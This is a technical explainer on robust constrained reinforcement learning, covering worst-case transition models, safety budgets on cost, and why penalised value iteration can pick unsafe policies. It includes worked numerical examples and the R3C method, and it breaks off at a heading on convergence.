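# Robust constrained reinforcement learning: finding policies that stay safe under the worst-case transition model

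## The problem: keeping to a safety budget when the environment model may be wrong

Robust constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for finding decision rules that keep some unwanted quantity, such as wear, energy use or collisions, under a limit when the designer knows only roughly how the environment behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to improve a single score. Some researchers had added a safety limit to this, and others had planned for the worst of many possible environments, before anyone combined the two. For example, a two-legged robot might learn to walk in a simulator and then have to walk on a real floor. It should cover ground quickly, but its joints should not spend too much time turning faster than their design allows.

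### One known model

A Markov decision process describes the robot's task mathematically. At every step the robot is in some state $s$ (the angles and speeds of its joints, say) and takes an action $a$, a set of motor commands. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ for the ground it covers and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities make up the transition model, also called the transition kernel, and a simulator draws samples from such a model. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

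A policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions. The most general policies can use the whole history of states and actions, but they can be difficult to store and deploy (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A Markov policy uses only the current state and possibly the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these policies may choose actions deterministically or at random.

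The usual measure of success is the expected discounted total

$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. The value function $v(s)$ is this total for a robot that starts in state $s$. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

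$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the highest sum the robot can get of immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it lands in. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for $v$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. In this setting, at least one optimal policy is always deterministic and stationary, a standard fact restated in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026). This is no longer guaranteed with a safety budget.

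### A budget on cost

The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$, here a penalty for every step on which a joint turns too fast, and a budget $\beta$. The task is to maximise $J_r(\pi,P)$ subject to $J_c(\pi,P)\le\beta$, where $J_c$ is the expected discounted total of the cost. Because the budget limits an expectation, a single run may exceed it. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability of a large total and a limit that must hold at every step. The robust problem below constrains only the expected total, so "safe" here means that this total stays within the budget.

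When the transition model is known, linear programming solves the problem, as Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) recall from Altman's book. The trick is to stop treating the policy as the unknown and to work with its visit weights,

$$d(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. (The literature calls $d$ the occupancy measure.) Total reward is then $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and total cost is $\sum d(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both linear in $d$. The weights must be non-negative and must balance:

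$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The weight on each state $s$ equals the probability $\mu(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted weight that flows in through transitions. These conditions define a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the budget adds one more linear constraint. A linear-programming solver finds the best point, and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total weight on $s$ gives the policy's probability of choosing $a$ in $s$.

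The other classical route puts a price on cost. For a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, form the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi,P)-\beta\big),$$

maximise it over policies, and then look for the $\lambda$ that makes this maximum as small as possible. For any fixed $\lambda$ the inner problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda c$, so value iteration applies unchanged. The method is exact when the duality gap, the difference between the best feasible value and the value that the search over $\lambda$ returns, is zero. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no gap under suitable conditions, for a class of problems that includes discounted costs.

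A robot with a single state illustrates both methods. Suppose running earns 1 per step at a cost of 1, walking earns 0.4 at no cost, $\gamma=0.9$ (so totals are ten times the per-step figures) and the budget is 5. Always running earns 10 but costs 10, which exceeds the budget. Always walking earns 4. Choosing between them by a fair coin at each step earns 7 and costs exactly 5, and the linear program finds this mixture with visit weights of 5 on each action. The right multiplier is 0.6, at which running and walking are worth the same after the penalty and the Lagrangian equals 7 for every policy. Since even always running ties with the fair coin, the budget is needed to single out the mixture. Randomizing can be a nuisance in practice. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where the actions are treatments and a doctor may reasonably question choosing them at random.

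### The same policy on different physics

All of this takes the transition model $P$ as given, but a simulator's $P$ never quite matches that of the real environment. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) measured how this mismatch affects a policy's ability to stay within its cost limit. They trained a conventional constrained learner, which accounts for the limit but not for model error, on ten simulated control tasks involving a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. In each task it learned to solve the problem while keeping average cost within the limit. They then froze the policy and changed the simulated physics. As the change grew, the reward fell and the average cost exceeded the limit by a larger amount.

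The best measure of the effect's size comes from the wider comparison on six tasks, which used physics not included in training. The conventional learner exceeded the safety limits by 0.18 on average, a substantial violation given that the limits were 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the tasks and 0.7 in the sixth. However, the perturbations were large. The walker's torso was 40 to 90 percent longer than in training, and the pole was up to eight times heavier. A carefully calibrated simulator would presumably be closer to the real physics, so the test is better evidence that constraint satisfaction fails to carry over than of how badly it fails on a typical real machine.

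### A set of models in place of one

The robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of models and scores each policy by its worst-case value, $\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_r(\pi,P)$. The simulator's own model, or the estimate from data, is the nominal model, and $\mathcal{U}$ usually surrounds it. One common choice allows the next-state probabilities for each state and action to differ from the nominal ones by at most a radius $\psi$, adding up the absolute differences. With $n$ observed transitions for a state and action, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the radius

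$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S\,A\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

makes the set contain the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, a hundred observations give a radius of about 0.52, which lets roughly a quarter of the probability move from one next state to another. Ten thousand observations bring it down to 0.05. Honest sets built from little data are wide.

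Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out how to plan against such sets in the early 2000s; both papers appeared in journals in 2005. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the problem as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the transition model that hurts most. The game becomes tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action places no restriction on the choice for any other. The worst case then splits into small separate problems and the Bellman equation survives in a robust form:

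$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

The update on the right is the robust Bellman operator. Suppose that after a push-off the robot lands either in a clean stride, with future reward 10, or in a stumble, with future reward 0, and that the nominal probability of a clean stride is 0.9. A radius of 0.2 lets 0.1 of the probability move, so in the worst case the probability of a clean stride is 0.8 and the expected future reward drops from 9 to 8. Repeating the update converges as before, and a deterministic stationary policy is again enough. Nilim and El Ghaoui minimise cost, whereas Iyengar maximises reward. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they showed that for several statistically motivated sets, robustness increases the computation by only a logarithmic factor in the required accuracy.

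The recursion lets the adversary switch transition models at every step, whereas the real floor has a single transition model, which is fixed but unknown. They also proved that this difference does not change the optimal value in discounted problems without a time limit.

Independence across states is harder to justify. A slippery floor is slippery under both feet, yet a rectangular set allows low friction at push-off together with high friction at landing. Iyengar warned that the assumption is not always appropriate. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a ball of plausible models is enclosed in the smallest rectangular set that holds it, the ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. With ten uncertain numbers, a ball fills about a quarter of one percent of the box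 around it. Volume is only a rough guide to how far the worst-case value falls, since a huge set may contain no very harmful model, but rectangular sets clearly err towards caution.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) relaxes full independence by letting the model's errors for different actions in the same state depend on each other, while keeping errors in different states independent. The problem remains tractable, although the best policy may have to randomise. The paper also proves that without such structure the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. Even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is this hard. Probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so the total reward is not a convex function of the transition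 model, and when the choice of transition probabilities in one state restricts the choices in others, the minimisation cannot be done state by state. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the proof encodes an integer program (an optimisation problem over whole numbers) by turning each of its constraints into a flat face of the uncertainty set.

That argument needs sets with many flat faces. Kumar and colleagues observe that it does not cover smooth balls around the nominal model, and they offer a method for evaluating policies on those. Finding a good policy is still hard, even when the set is small. With only two candidate models, we can evaluate a policy by computing its value under each, but Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best deterministic Markov policy for a fixed-length task is NP-hard even then.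 Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that the known non-rectangular models are tractable only under an extra assumption on the rewards, which also makes them equivalent to rectangular ones, so for now a usable recursion requires rectangularity.

### Two worst cases

Putting the budget and the uncertainty set together gives the robust constrained Markov decision process:

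$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_r(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P'\in\mathcal{U}}J_c(\pi,P')\le\beta.$$

A policy is feasible if its worst-case cost is within the budget. In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) posed the problem to address transfer from simulators to real machines, and wrote the main objective as a cost to minimise. The same year, Mankowitz and colleagues posed it in the form above, along with a milder version that considers the worst case only for the cost.

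The two transition models in the formula, $P$ and $P'$, can differ. In the push-off example, suppose that a clean stride keeps the robot moving fast and brings a future cost of 3, while a stumble slows the joints and brings a cost of 1. The probability of a clean stride can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Reward is lowest at 0.8, where it is 8 and the cost is 2.6. Cost is highest at 1, where it is 3 and the reward is 10. The robust problem therefore assigns this policy a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, although no single model in the set produces both. Both numbers are still valid guarantees, because whichever model is true, the robot earns a reward of at least 8 and incurs a cost of at most 3. If the budget were 2.8, the policy would just meet it in the simulator, where the probability of a clean stride is 0.9, but would be infeasible in the robust problem.

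Checking a given policy is straightforward when the set of transition models is rectangular, because one recursion with a minimum computes the worst-case reward and another with a maximum computes the worst-case cost. Choosing a policy is much harder, since neither classical method works unchanged. The linear program's balance equations use a single transition model, but the worst-case reward and cost may come from different models with different visit weights. A multiplier still combines the two totals into one number, but the minimum in the robust Bellman equation is not linear, so $r-\lambda c$ cannot replace $r$ there. Even an exact search over multipliers may miss the best feasible policy.

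## Why value iteration on reward minus penalty gives the wrong answer

When an uncertainty set replaces the known model, value iteration on the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ with the robust Bellman operator still converges. But the resulting value can be far too high, and the resulting policy may exceed a budget that another policy would have met with almost as much reward.

### The worst-case backup

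A backup computes the value of a state and action from the values of the states that may come next. The ordinary backup is the expectation $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$, or $p\cdot v$ for short. The worst-case backup is the smallest such expectation over the candidate probabilities for that state and action:

$$\sigma_{s,a}(v)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}p\cdot v.$$

In this notation, the robust Bellman operator of the previous section is

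$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}(v)\big].$$

Value iteration works with this operator for the same reasons as with the ordinary one. The worst-case backup $\sigma$ is monotone because if every next state becomes more valuable, $p\cdot v$ rises for every $p$, so the minimum rises too. Adding a constant $k$ to all values adds $k$ to the backup, because probabilities sum to one. If two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $e$ in any state, then $v\le w+e$ everywhere, so $\sigma(v)\le\sigma(w)+e$. The same holds with $v$ and $w$ swapped, so the backups also differ by at most $e$. Discounting shrinks this difference to $\gamma e$, and neither adding the reward nor maximizing over actions can enlarge it. The operator is therefore a contraction, so it has a single fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting guess. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes bring the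 error below one percent of its initial size.

Grand-Clément gives this proof without assuming that the set of models is rectangular. The limit is the best worst-case value when the set is rectangular, but for other sets the iteration converges just as fast, possibly to a number that isn't any policy's worst-case value. He also proves a converse, that the limit is right for every reward, starting point and discount factor only if the set, after adding all mixtures of its models, is rectangular at least across states. So convergence alone is weak evidence that an operator computes what its designer wants.

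For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément describes the adversary's task as a Markov decision process with the same states. The adversary's actions are the probability vectors in the uncertainty set, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. This process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so a single transition model is worst from every starting state. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case value of the agent's policy is therefore its ordinary value under that model. A constrained problem has two such adversaries, one for the reward and one for the cost.

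### Computing the worst case

Each pass of robust value iteration solves a small minimisation over the uncertainty set for every state and action, and the difficulty depends on the set's shape. For example, if three possible next states have values 0, 4 and 10 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the nominal expectation is 6.2.

An interval set puts a lower and an upper bound on each probability. We find the minimum expectation by starting every probability at its lower bound, then giving the leftover probability to the least valuable state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next least valuable, and so on. If the bounds are 0.1 above and below the nominal probabilities, the lower bounds add up to 0.7. The least valuable state gets 0.2 of the remaining 0.3, and the middle one gets 0.1. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expectation falls to 5.2.

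A total-variation set limits how much probability can move in total. This limit is half the radius $\psi$ of the previous section, because $\psi$ counts each movement twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. The adversary takes probability from the most valuable state and gives it to the least valuable. If 0.2 can move, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expectation becomes 4.2. Most of the computation is sorting the states by value.

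A third kind of set limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p\log(p/\bar p)\le\kappa$, where $\bar p$ is the nominal distribution. The worst case tilts the nominal probabilities smoothly towards bad states, $p(s')\propto\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\theta}$, and a one-dimensional search finds the temperature $\theta$:

$$\sigma(v)=\max_{\theta>0}\Big[-\theta\kappa-\theta\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\theta}\Big].$$

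With $\kappa=0.021$, the temperature is about 20, the probabilities are roughly 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40, and the expectation is 5.4. The search for the temperature has to run for every state and action, which Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) consider too computationally demanding in practice. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, they fix the temperature and use the tilted distribution directly. This is fast, but it makes the size of the uncertainty set depend on the scale of the values. At a fixed temperature of 20, doubling all three values raises the implied $\kappa$ from 0.021 to 0.084. If reward and cost are on different scales, a shared temperature therefore protects them against model errors of different sizes.

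The contamination set is the easiest. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the adversary chooses it freely, so

$$\sigma(v)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar p\cdot v+\varepsilon\min_{s'}v(s').$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the example gives 5.58. This procedure needs no sorting, but it lets the adversary send the agent to any state, including those with probability zero under the nominal model. A Kullback–Leibler set doesn't allow this, because a nominal probability of zero stays at zero. For cost, all four procedures run in reverse and return the largest expectation.

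Saving computation is a poor reason to merge reward and cost into one recursion if a fast algorithm is available for the robust update. In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann timed one update of an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary update took 0.04 seconds. The robust update, over sets like the total-variation set above, took 1.1 minutes with a commercial linear-programming solver and 0.6 seconds with a specialised algorithm. When the errors for different actions in a state could depend on each other, the solver took 16.7 minutes and the specialised algorithm 0.7 seconds. With the specialised algorithm, a second recursion for the cost therefore adds less than a second per pass.

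### Where the values stop adding up

With one known model, merging them is harmless. An expectation is linear, $p\cdot(u+v)=p\cdot u+p\cdot v$, so if $v_r$ and $v_c$ are a policy's reward and cost values, $v_r-\lambda v_c$ is its value for the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The minimum over a set obeys only an inequality:

$$\min_{p}\,p\cdot(u+v)\;\ge\;\min_{p}\,p\cdot u+\min_{p}\,p\cdot v.$$

This holds because, at the $p$ that attains the minimum on the left, $p\cdot u$ and $p\cdot v$ are each at least as large as their own minimum. The two sides are equal only if some single $p$ is worst for both $u$ and $v$.

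The penalty enters with a minus sign, and the minimum of $-\lambda\,p\cdot v_c$ is $-\lambda$ times the maximum of $p\cdot v_c$. Hence

$$\min_{p}\,p\cdot(v_r-\lambda v_c)\;\ge\;\min_{p}\,p\cdot v_r-\lambda\max_{p}\,p\cdot v_c.$$

On the right, reward and cost are each evaluated under their own worst-case distribution, as the robust constrained problem requires. On the left they share one distribution, so the adversary has to trade off lowering the reward against raising the cost. Suppose the agent reaches a state with reward 10 and cost 10 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise reaches a state where both are 0. The worst-case reward is 3 and the worst-case cost is 7, so the right side is $3 - 7 = -4$ at $\lambda=1$. The left side is 0 because reward and cost cancel whatever the probability.

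Combined value iteration, as the rest of this section uses the term, is repeated application of

$$(T_\lambda v)(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}(v)\big].$$

Russel, Benosman and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, published this operator as the Bellman optimality equation for robust constrained problems. They correctly showed that it is a contraction, since $r-\lambda c$ is a reward function like any other. The problem is in an earlier step, where they derive the operator's objective in their appendix. They start correctly, with one worst-case model for the reward and another for the cost, and note that the two are distinct. They then keep only one of them, on the grounds that reward and cost are coupled in reality. They suggest choosing the model according to the designer's priorities, or choosing whichever gives the higher objective while meeting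 the constraint.

Reward and cost are coupled because a robot collects both on the same floor. But the designer does not know which floor it will be, so dropping the worst-case model for either reward or cost gives up the guarantee on that quantity.

Later papers reject the shortcut. Ganguly and colleagues state that robust value iteration cannot optimise the Lagrangian even when the multiplier is fixed. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) identify the same obstacle as the inequality above, which is that the Lagrangian becomes a sum of totals under different models rather than one total under one model.

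### A worked example

Value iteration on reward minus penalty can produce a wrong policy even in a task with one chance event and two decisions. The agent first moves at random to state A or state B, and the designer knows only that the probability of reaching A is between 0.3 and 0.7. State A gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, and state B gives neither. In either state, the agent chooses whether to "push", which adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and then the task ends. The example has no discounting and a multiplier of 1, and it omits the constant $\lambda\beta$ because it is the same for every policy.

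Combined value iteration works backwards from the end. In A, pushing gives $12-11=1$ and not pushing gives $10-10=0$. In B, pushing gives $2-1=1$ and not pushing gives 0. Value iteration therefore chooses to push in both states. Both are then worth 1, so the reported value is $+1$ regardless of the probability of reaching A.

The true value of the same policy uses separate worst cases for reward and cost. Reward is lowest when the probability of A is 0.3, at $0.3\times12+0.7\times2=5.0$. Cost is highest when the probability is 0.7, at $0.7\times11+0.3\times1=8.0$. The true value is therefore $5.0-8.0=-3.0$. Pushing only in B has a worst-case reward of $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$ and a worst-case cost of $0.7\times10+0.3\times1=7.3$, so its true value is slightly better, at $-2.9$.

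| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | True value | Value in combined iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in A and B | 5.0 | 8.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Push only in B | 4.4 | 7.3 | −2.9 | +0.3 |
| Never push | 3.0 | 7.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| Push only in A | 3.6 | 7.7 | −4.1 | +0.3 |

The two leading policies differ by only 0.1 in true value, but with a budget of 7.5, pushing in both states is unsafe and pushing only in B is safe. Pushing only in A also gets as high a combined figure as pushing only in B, although it has less reward and a higher cost.

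A designer who noticed the violation would probably raise the multiplier. In combined value iteration, pushing gains $2-\lambda$ in both A and B, so the agent pushes in both states when $\lambda<2$ and in neither when $\lambda>2$. Never pushing is safe, but its guaranteed reward is only 3.0. At $\lambda=2$ all four policies tie in the backward pass, so it gives no reason to choose pushing only in B. When the worst cases for reward and penalty are computed separately, pushing only in B is the best policy for every multiplier between about 0.86 and 4.67.

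The agent can do slightly better by randomising. If it always pushes in B and pushes with probability 2/7 in A, it uses the whole budget of 7.5 and guarantees a reward of about 4.57. At a multiplier of 6/7, the lower end of the range just given, the true Lagrangian has the same value whether or not the agent pushes in A. So multipliers can work in this example if the calculation behind them is correct.

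### The problem that combined value iteration solves

For a rectangular set, the limit of combined value iteration is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\big[J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda J_c(\pi,P)\big],$$

in which a single model $P$ must be bad for reward minus penalty. This is a legitimate problem, and sometimes the one a designer has. Russel and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays fines for traffic violations. Suppose that the owner pays the fines out of the earnings and cares only about the balance. Then one unknown world determines both amounts, and combined value iteration with $\lambda=1$ correctly finds the best guaranteed balance. In the A/B example, pushing in both states does yield a balance of $+1$ under every model in the set. Its cost meanwhile ranges from 4.0 to 8.0, and a budget on fines alone concerns that range.

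The two problems coincide for a policy if a single model is worst for both its reward and its cost. If the cost of 10 were moved from A to B, bad luck would mean both no reward and a high cost. A probability of 0.3 for A would then be worst for both, whether or not the agent pushes, and combined value iteration would be exact. A robot that falls over may be like this, since a fall loses ground and damages joints. But when a robot runs, the states in which it covers the most ground are also those in which its joints turn fastest. Combined value iteration goes wrong in tasks like running, where reward and cost rise together, and these are also the tasks in which a cost budget limits the pursuit of reward.

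The value that combined value iteration returns is still useful as an upper bound. By the inequality above, every policy's combined value is at least as high as its true Lagrangian, so at a given multiplier no policy's true Lagrangian can exceed the returned value. A designer can compute the returned policy's true Lagrangian with two separate recursions and subtract it from this bound. The policy falls short of the best one by at most the difference, so it is optimal for that multiplier if the difference is zero. In the example, the difference is 4 and the actual shortfall is 0.1, so this check can be very loose.

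### A different price of cost in each state

Even with separate estimates of worst-case reward and worst-case cost, choosing actions greedily can still give the wrong policy. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate the two separately when they evaluate a policy, then subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. A greedy step added to this method would pick the action with the highest difference in each state. In the A/B example, it compares $12-11$ with $10-10$ in A and $2-1$ with 0 in B. These numbers are all correct now, but the greedy step again chooses to push in both states, which is the same wrong policy as before.

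The greedy step ignores how often the agent gets to each state. Let $d_r(s)$ be the visit weight of state $s$ under the model that is worst for the policy's reward, and $d_c(s)$ its visit weight under the model that is worst for the policy's cost. Suppose that some other action in $s$ would bring $\Delta_r$ more future reward and $\Delta_c$ more future cost, each measured under its own worst-case model. By the policy gradient theorem, the standard formula for how a policy's total responds to a change in its action probabilities, shifting a little probability to that action changes the Lagrangian at the rate

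$$d_r(s)\,\Delta_r-\lambda\,d_c(s)\,\Delta_c.$$

If the action adds cost, the shift is worthwhile only when

$$\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_c}>\lambda\,\frac{d_c(s)}{d_r(s)}.$$

The right-hand side is the effective price of cost in state $s$. In A it is $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.33 at a multiplier of 1, and in B it is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. Pushing buys 2 units of reward per unit of cost, which is too little in A and more than enough in B. (The rule describes small changes, during which the worst-case models stay put. In this example they stay put for all policies, so it also holds for a complete switch from one action to the other.)

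The ratio explains why the greedy step is sound in simpler problems. With a single known model, $d_r$ and $d_c$ are the same, so the penalty multiplier is $\lambda$ in every state. In a robust problem without a budget, there is only one visit weight, and it multiplies the advantage of every action in a state equally, so it doesn't change which action is best.

When chance events follow one another, the ratios multiply. Suppose the agent can reach a state only by landing on the A side of three independent forks like this one. Its visit weight is $0.3^3=0.027$ under the worst case for reward and $0.7^3=0.343$ under the worst case for cost, so the effective penalty weight on cost there is 12.7 times the multiplier. The weight is infinite if the model that is worst for reward never leads to the state but the model that is worst for cost does. The agent should then simply minimise cost there,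 since extra reward in that state does not raise the worst-case reward. In the opposite case the weight is zero, and the agent can ignore cost in that state.

An ordinary Bellman equation can't supply these prices, because it chooses the best action in a state based on what may happen afterwards, while the visit weights depend on what happened before. If the agent starts in A instead of at the fork, its visit weight there is 1 under both models, so the price is 1 and pushing is right. But pushing in A is wrong when the agent starts at the fork. The state, the available actions and their consequences are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on what can happen after A can give the right answer in both.

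This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state the plan has reached. Kitamura and colleagues note that constraints can violate the principle, and they give this as one reason dynamic programming does not suit the robust constrained problem. A rectangular robust problem without a budget does satisfy the principle. Grand-Clément shows that such a problem, with convex uncertainty sets, has a single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The A/B example has no such policy when the multiplier is 1.

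Computing the multipliers with a forward pass does not guarantee the best policy. This method finds the two worst-case models for the current policy, computes both sets of visit weights, adjusts the multiplier in each state and then improves the policy. But the new policy changes the visit weights of later states and may change the worst-case models too, so the multipliers are out of date. Repeating these steps amounts to a local search, which the contraction argument does not cover. Another option is to let the policy remember how much of the budget is left, so that it can choose different actions in the same physical state.

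### One policy for several models

Part of the difficulty remains even if the adversaries stop reacting to the policy. With a fixed model $P$ for the reward and a different fixed model $P'$ for the cost, the task is to find one policy that maximises $J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda J_c(\pi,P')$, a weighted sum of its results in two different environments. Operations researchers call this a multi-model Markov decision process. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) adopts the formulation of Steimle and colleagues (2021), in which the models share states and actions, each model has a weight, and the planner maximises the weighted average of expected rewards.

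Dynamic programming has the same problem there. According to the 2024 paper, the value function no longer represents the value of being in a state, because the planner does not know which model is true. A model's importance in a state is its initial weight times the state's visit weight under that model. In the A/B example with $\lambda=1$, the reward's model and the cost's model start with equal weights, but in A their importances are 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. A unit of cost in A therefore counts $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times as much as a unit of reward.

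The problem's difficulty depends on whether the models share their transition probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that if they do, the weighted sum reduces to one ordinary decision process whose reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards. This is also why subtracting a penalty works when the model is known. If the transition probabilities differ, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for two equally weighted models.

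With many models, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that, for tasks of three or more steps, deciding whether any policy reaches a given average reward is NP-complete, and finding one that is guaranteed to earn more than seven-eighths of the best average is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a collection of models so that a policy corresponds to an assignment of true and false to the variables. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the matching policy earns the full reward in every model; otherwise, every policy falls short in some of them. The agent cannot use a different assignment in each model, because its policy responds to a given state the same way in all of them.

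The result for two models also applies to the Lagrangian with fixed $P$ and $P'$. Any two-model problem can be written in this form by taking the first model's reward as $r$ and the second model's reward, with its sign reversed, as $c$. Adding a constant makes $c$ non-negative without changing the ranking of policies. Maximising the Lagrangian for an arbitrary fixed pair of models is therefore NP-hard, so no rearrangement of the Bellman equation will give an efficient exact method for all pairs unless $\mathsf{P} = \mathsf{NP}$.

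This does not imply that the robust constrained problem is NP-hard for rectangular sets. In that problem, the two models are the worst cases for the current policy, so they can change when the policy does. A hardness proof would have to construct a rectangular set in which the adversaries choose the intended pair of models for every policy. In the A/B example they do choose the same pair for every policy, but the problem is easy because no decision affects which state the agent visits. The Lagrangian is also only a tool for handling the budget, so a method that never adds reward and penalty together might avoid the difficulty.

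The two-model problem also gives a reason to expect that, in principle, policies with memory can do better than Markov policies. For a policy that remembers its whole history, the weight on cost after a given history is $\lambda$ times the probability of the observed transitions under the cost's model, divided by their probability under the reward's model. A Markov policy has to use one average weight for all the histories that end in the same state. In the numerical tests of *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, however, the existing algorithms that compute policies with memory did worse than the paper's own method, which searches only among Markov policies.

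## Separate reward and cost estimates with a fixed multiplier

Reward and cost have different worst cases, so a natural fix is to estimate them separately and then subtract the penalty. In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues built a learner that does this and called its objective R3C, for "robust return, robust constraint". The method evaluates a given policy correctly, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy or the right multiplier.

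### One round of training

R3C trains two critics, which are learned estimates of a policy's future reward and future cost. The policy and the multiplier stay fixed during this step. The reward critic uses the lowest expected next value in the uncertainty set (the infimum), and the cost critic uses the highest (the supremum):

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_r(s'),$$

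$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_c(s').$$

Here $V_r(s')$ and $V_c(s')$ are the critics' values when the current policy chooses the action in $s'$. Only then does the learner combine the two:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a).$$

The budget doesn't appear because it would shift the value of every action equally.

For example, suppose a step earns a reward of 1 at no cost, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=2$. Three candidate models lead to next states with reward values of 8, 7 and 9 and cost values of 2, 1 and 3. The new reward estimate is $1+0.9\times7=7.3$, the new cost estimate is $0.9\times3=2.7$, and the combined value is $7.3-2\times2.7=1.9$. Combined value iteration would give 3.7 because it subtracts the penalty before taking the worst case.

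The learner then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q_\lambda$. Mankowitz and colleagues added R3C to two existing algorithms that do this differently. D4PG has a deterministic policy and moves its action in the direction that increases the critic's value. DMPO samples several actions in each state, gives more weight to those with higher values, and trains a randomised policy to imitate the weighted sample.

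The round ends with an update of the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_c(\pi,P)-\beta\Big)\Big\}.$$

If the worst-case cost exceeds the budget by 3 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.3. If the worst-case cost is below the budget, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. With $\eta=0$, the multiplier stays at the value the designer picked.

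### What the convergence theorem covers

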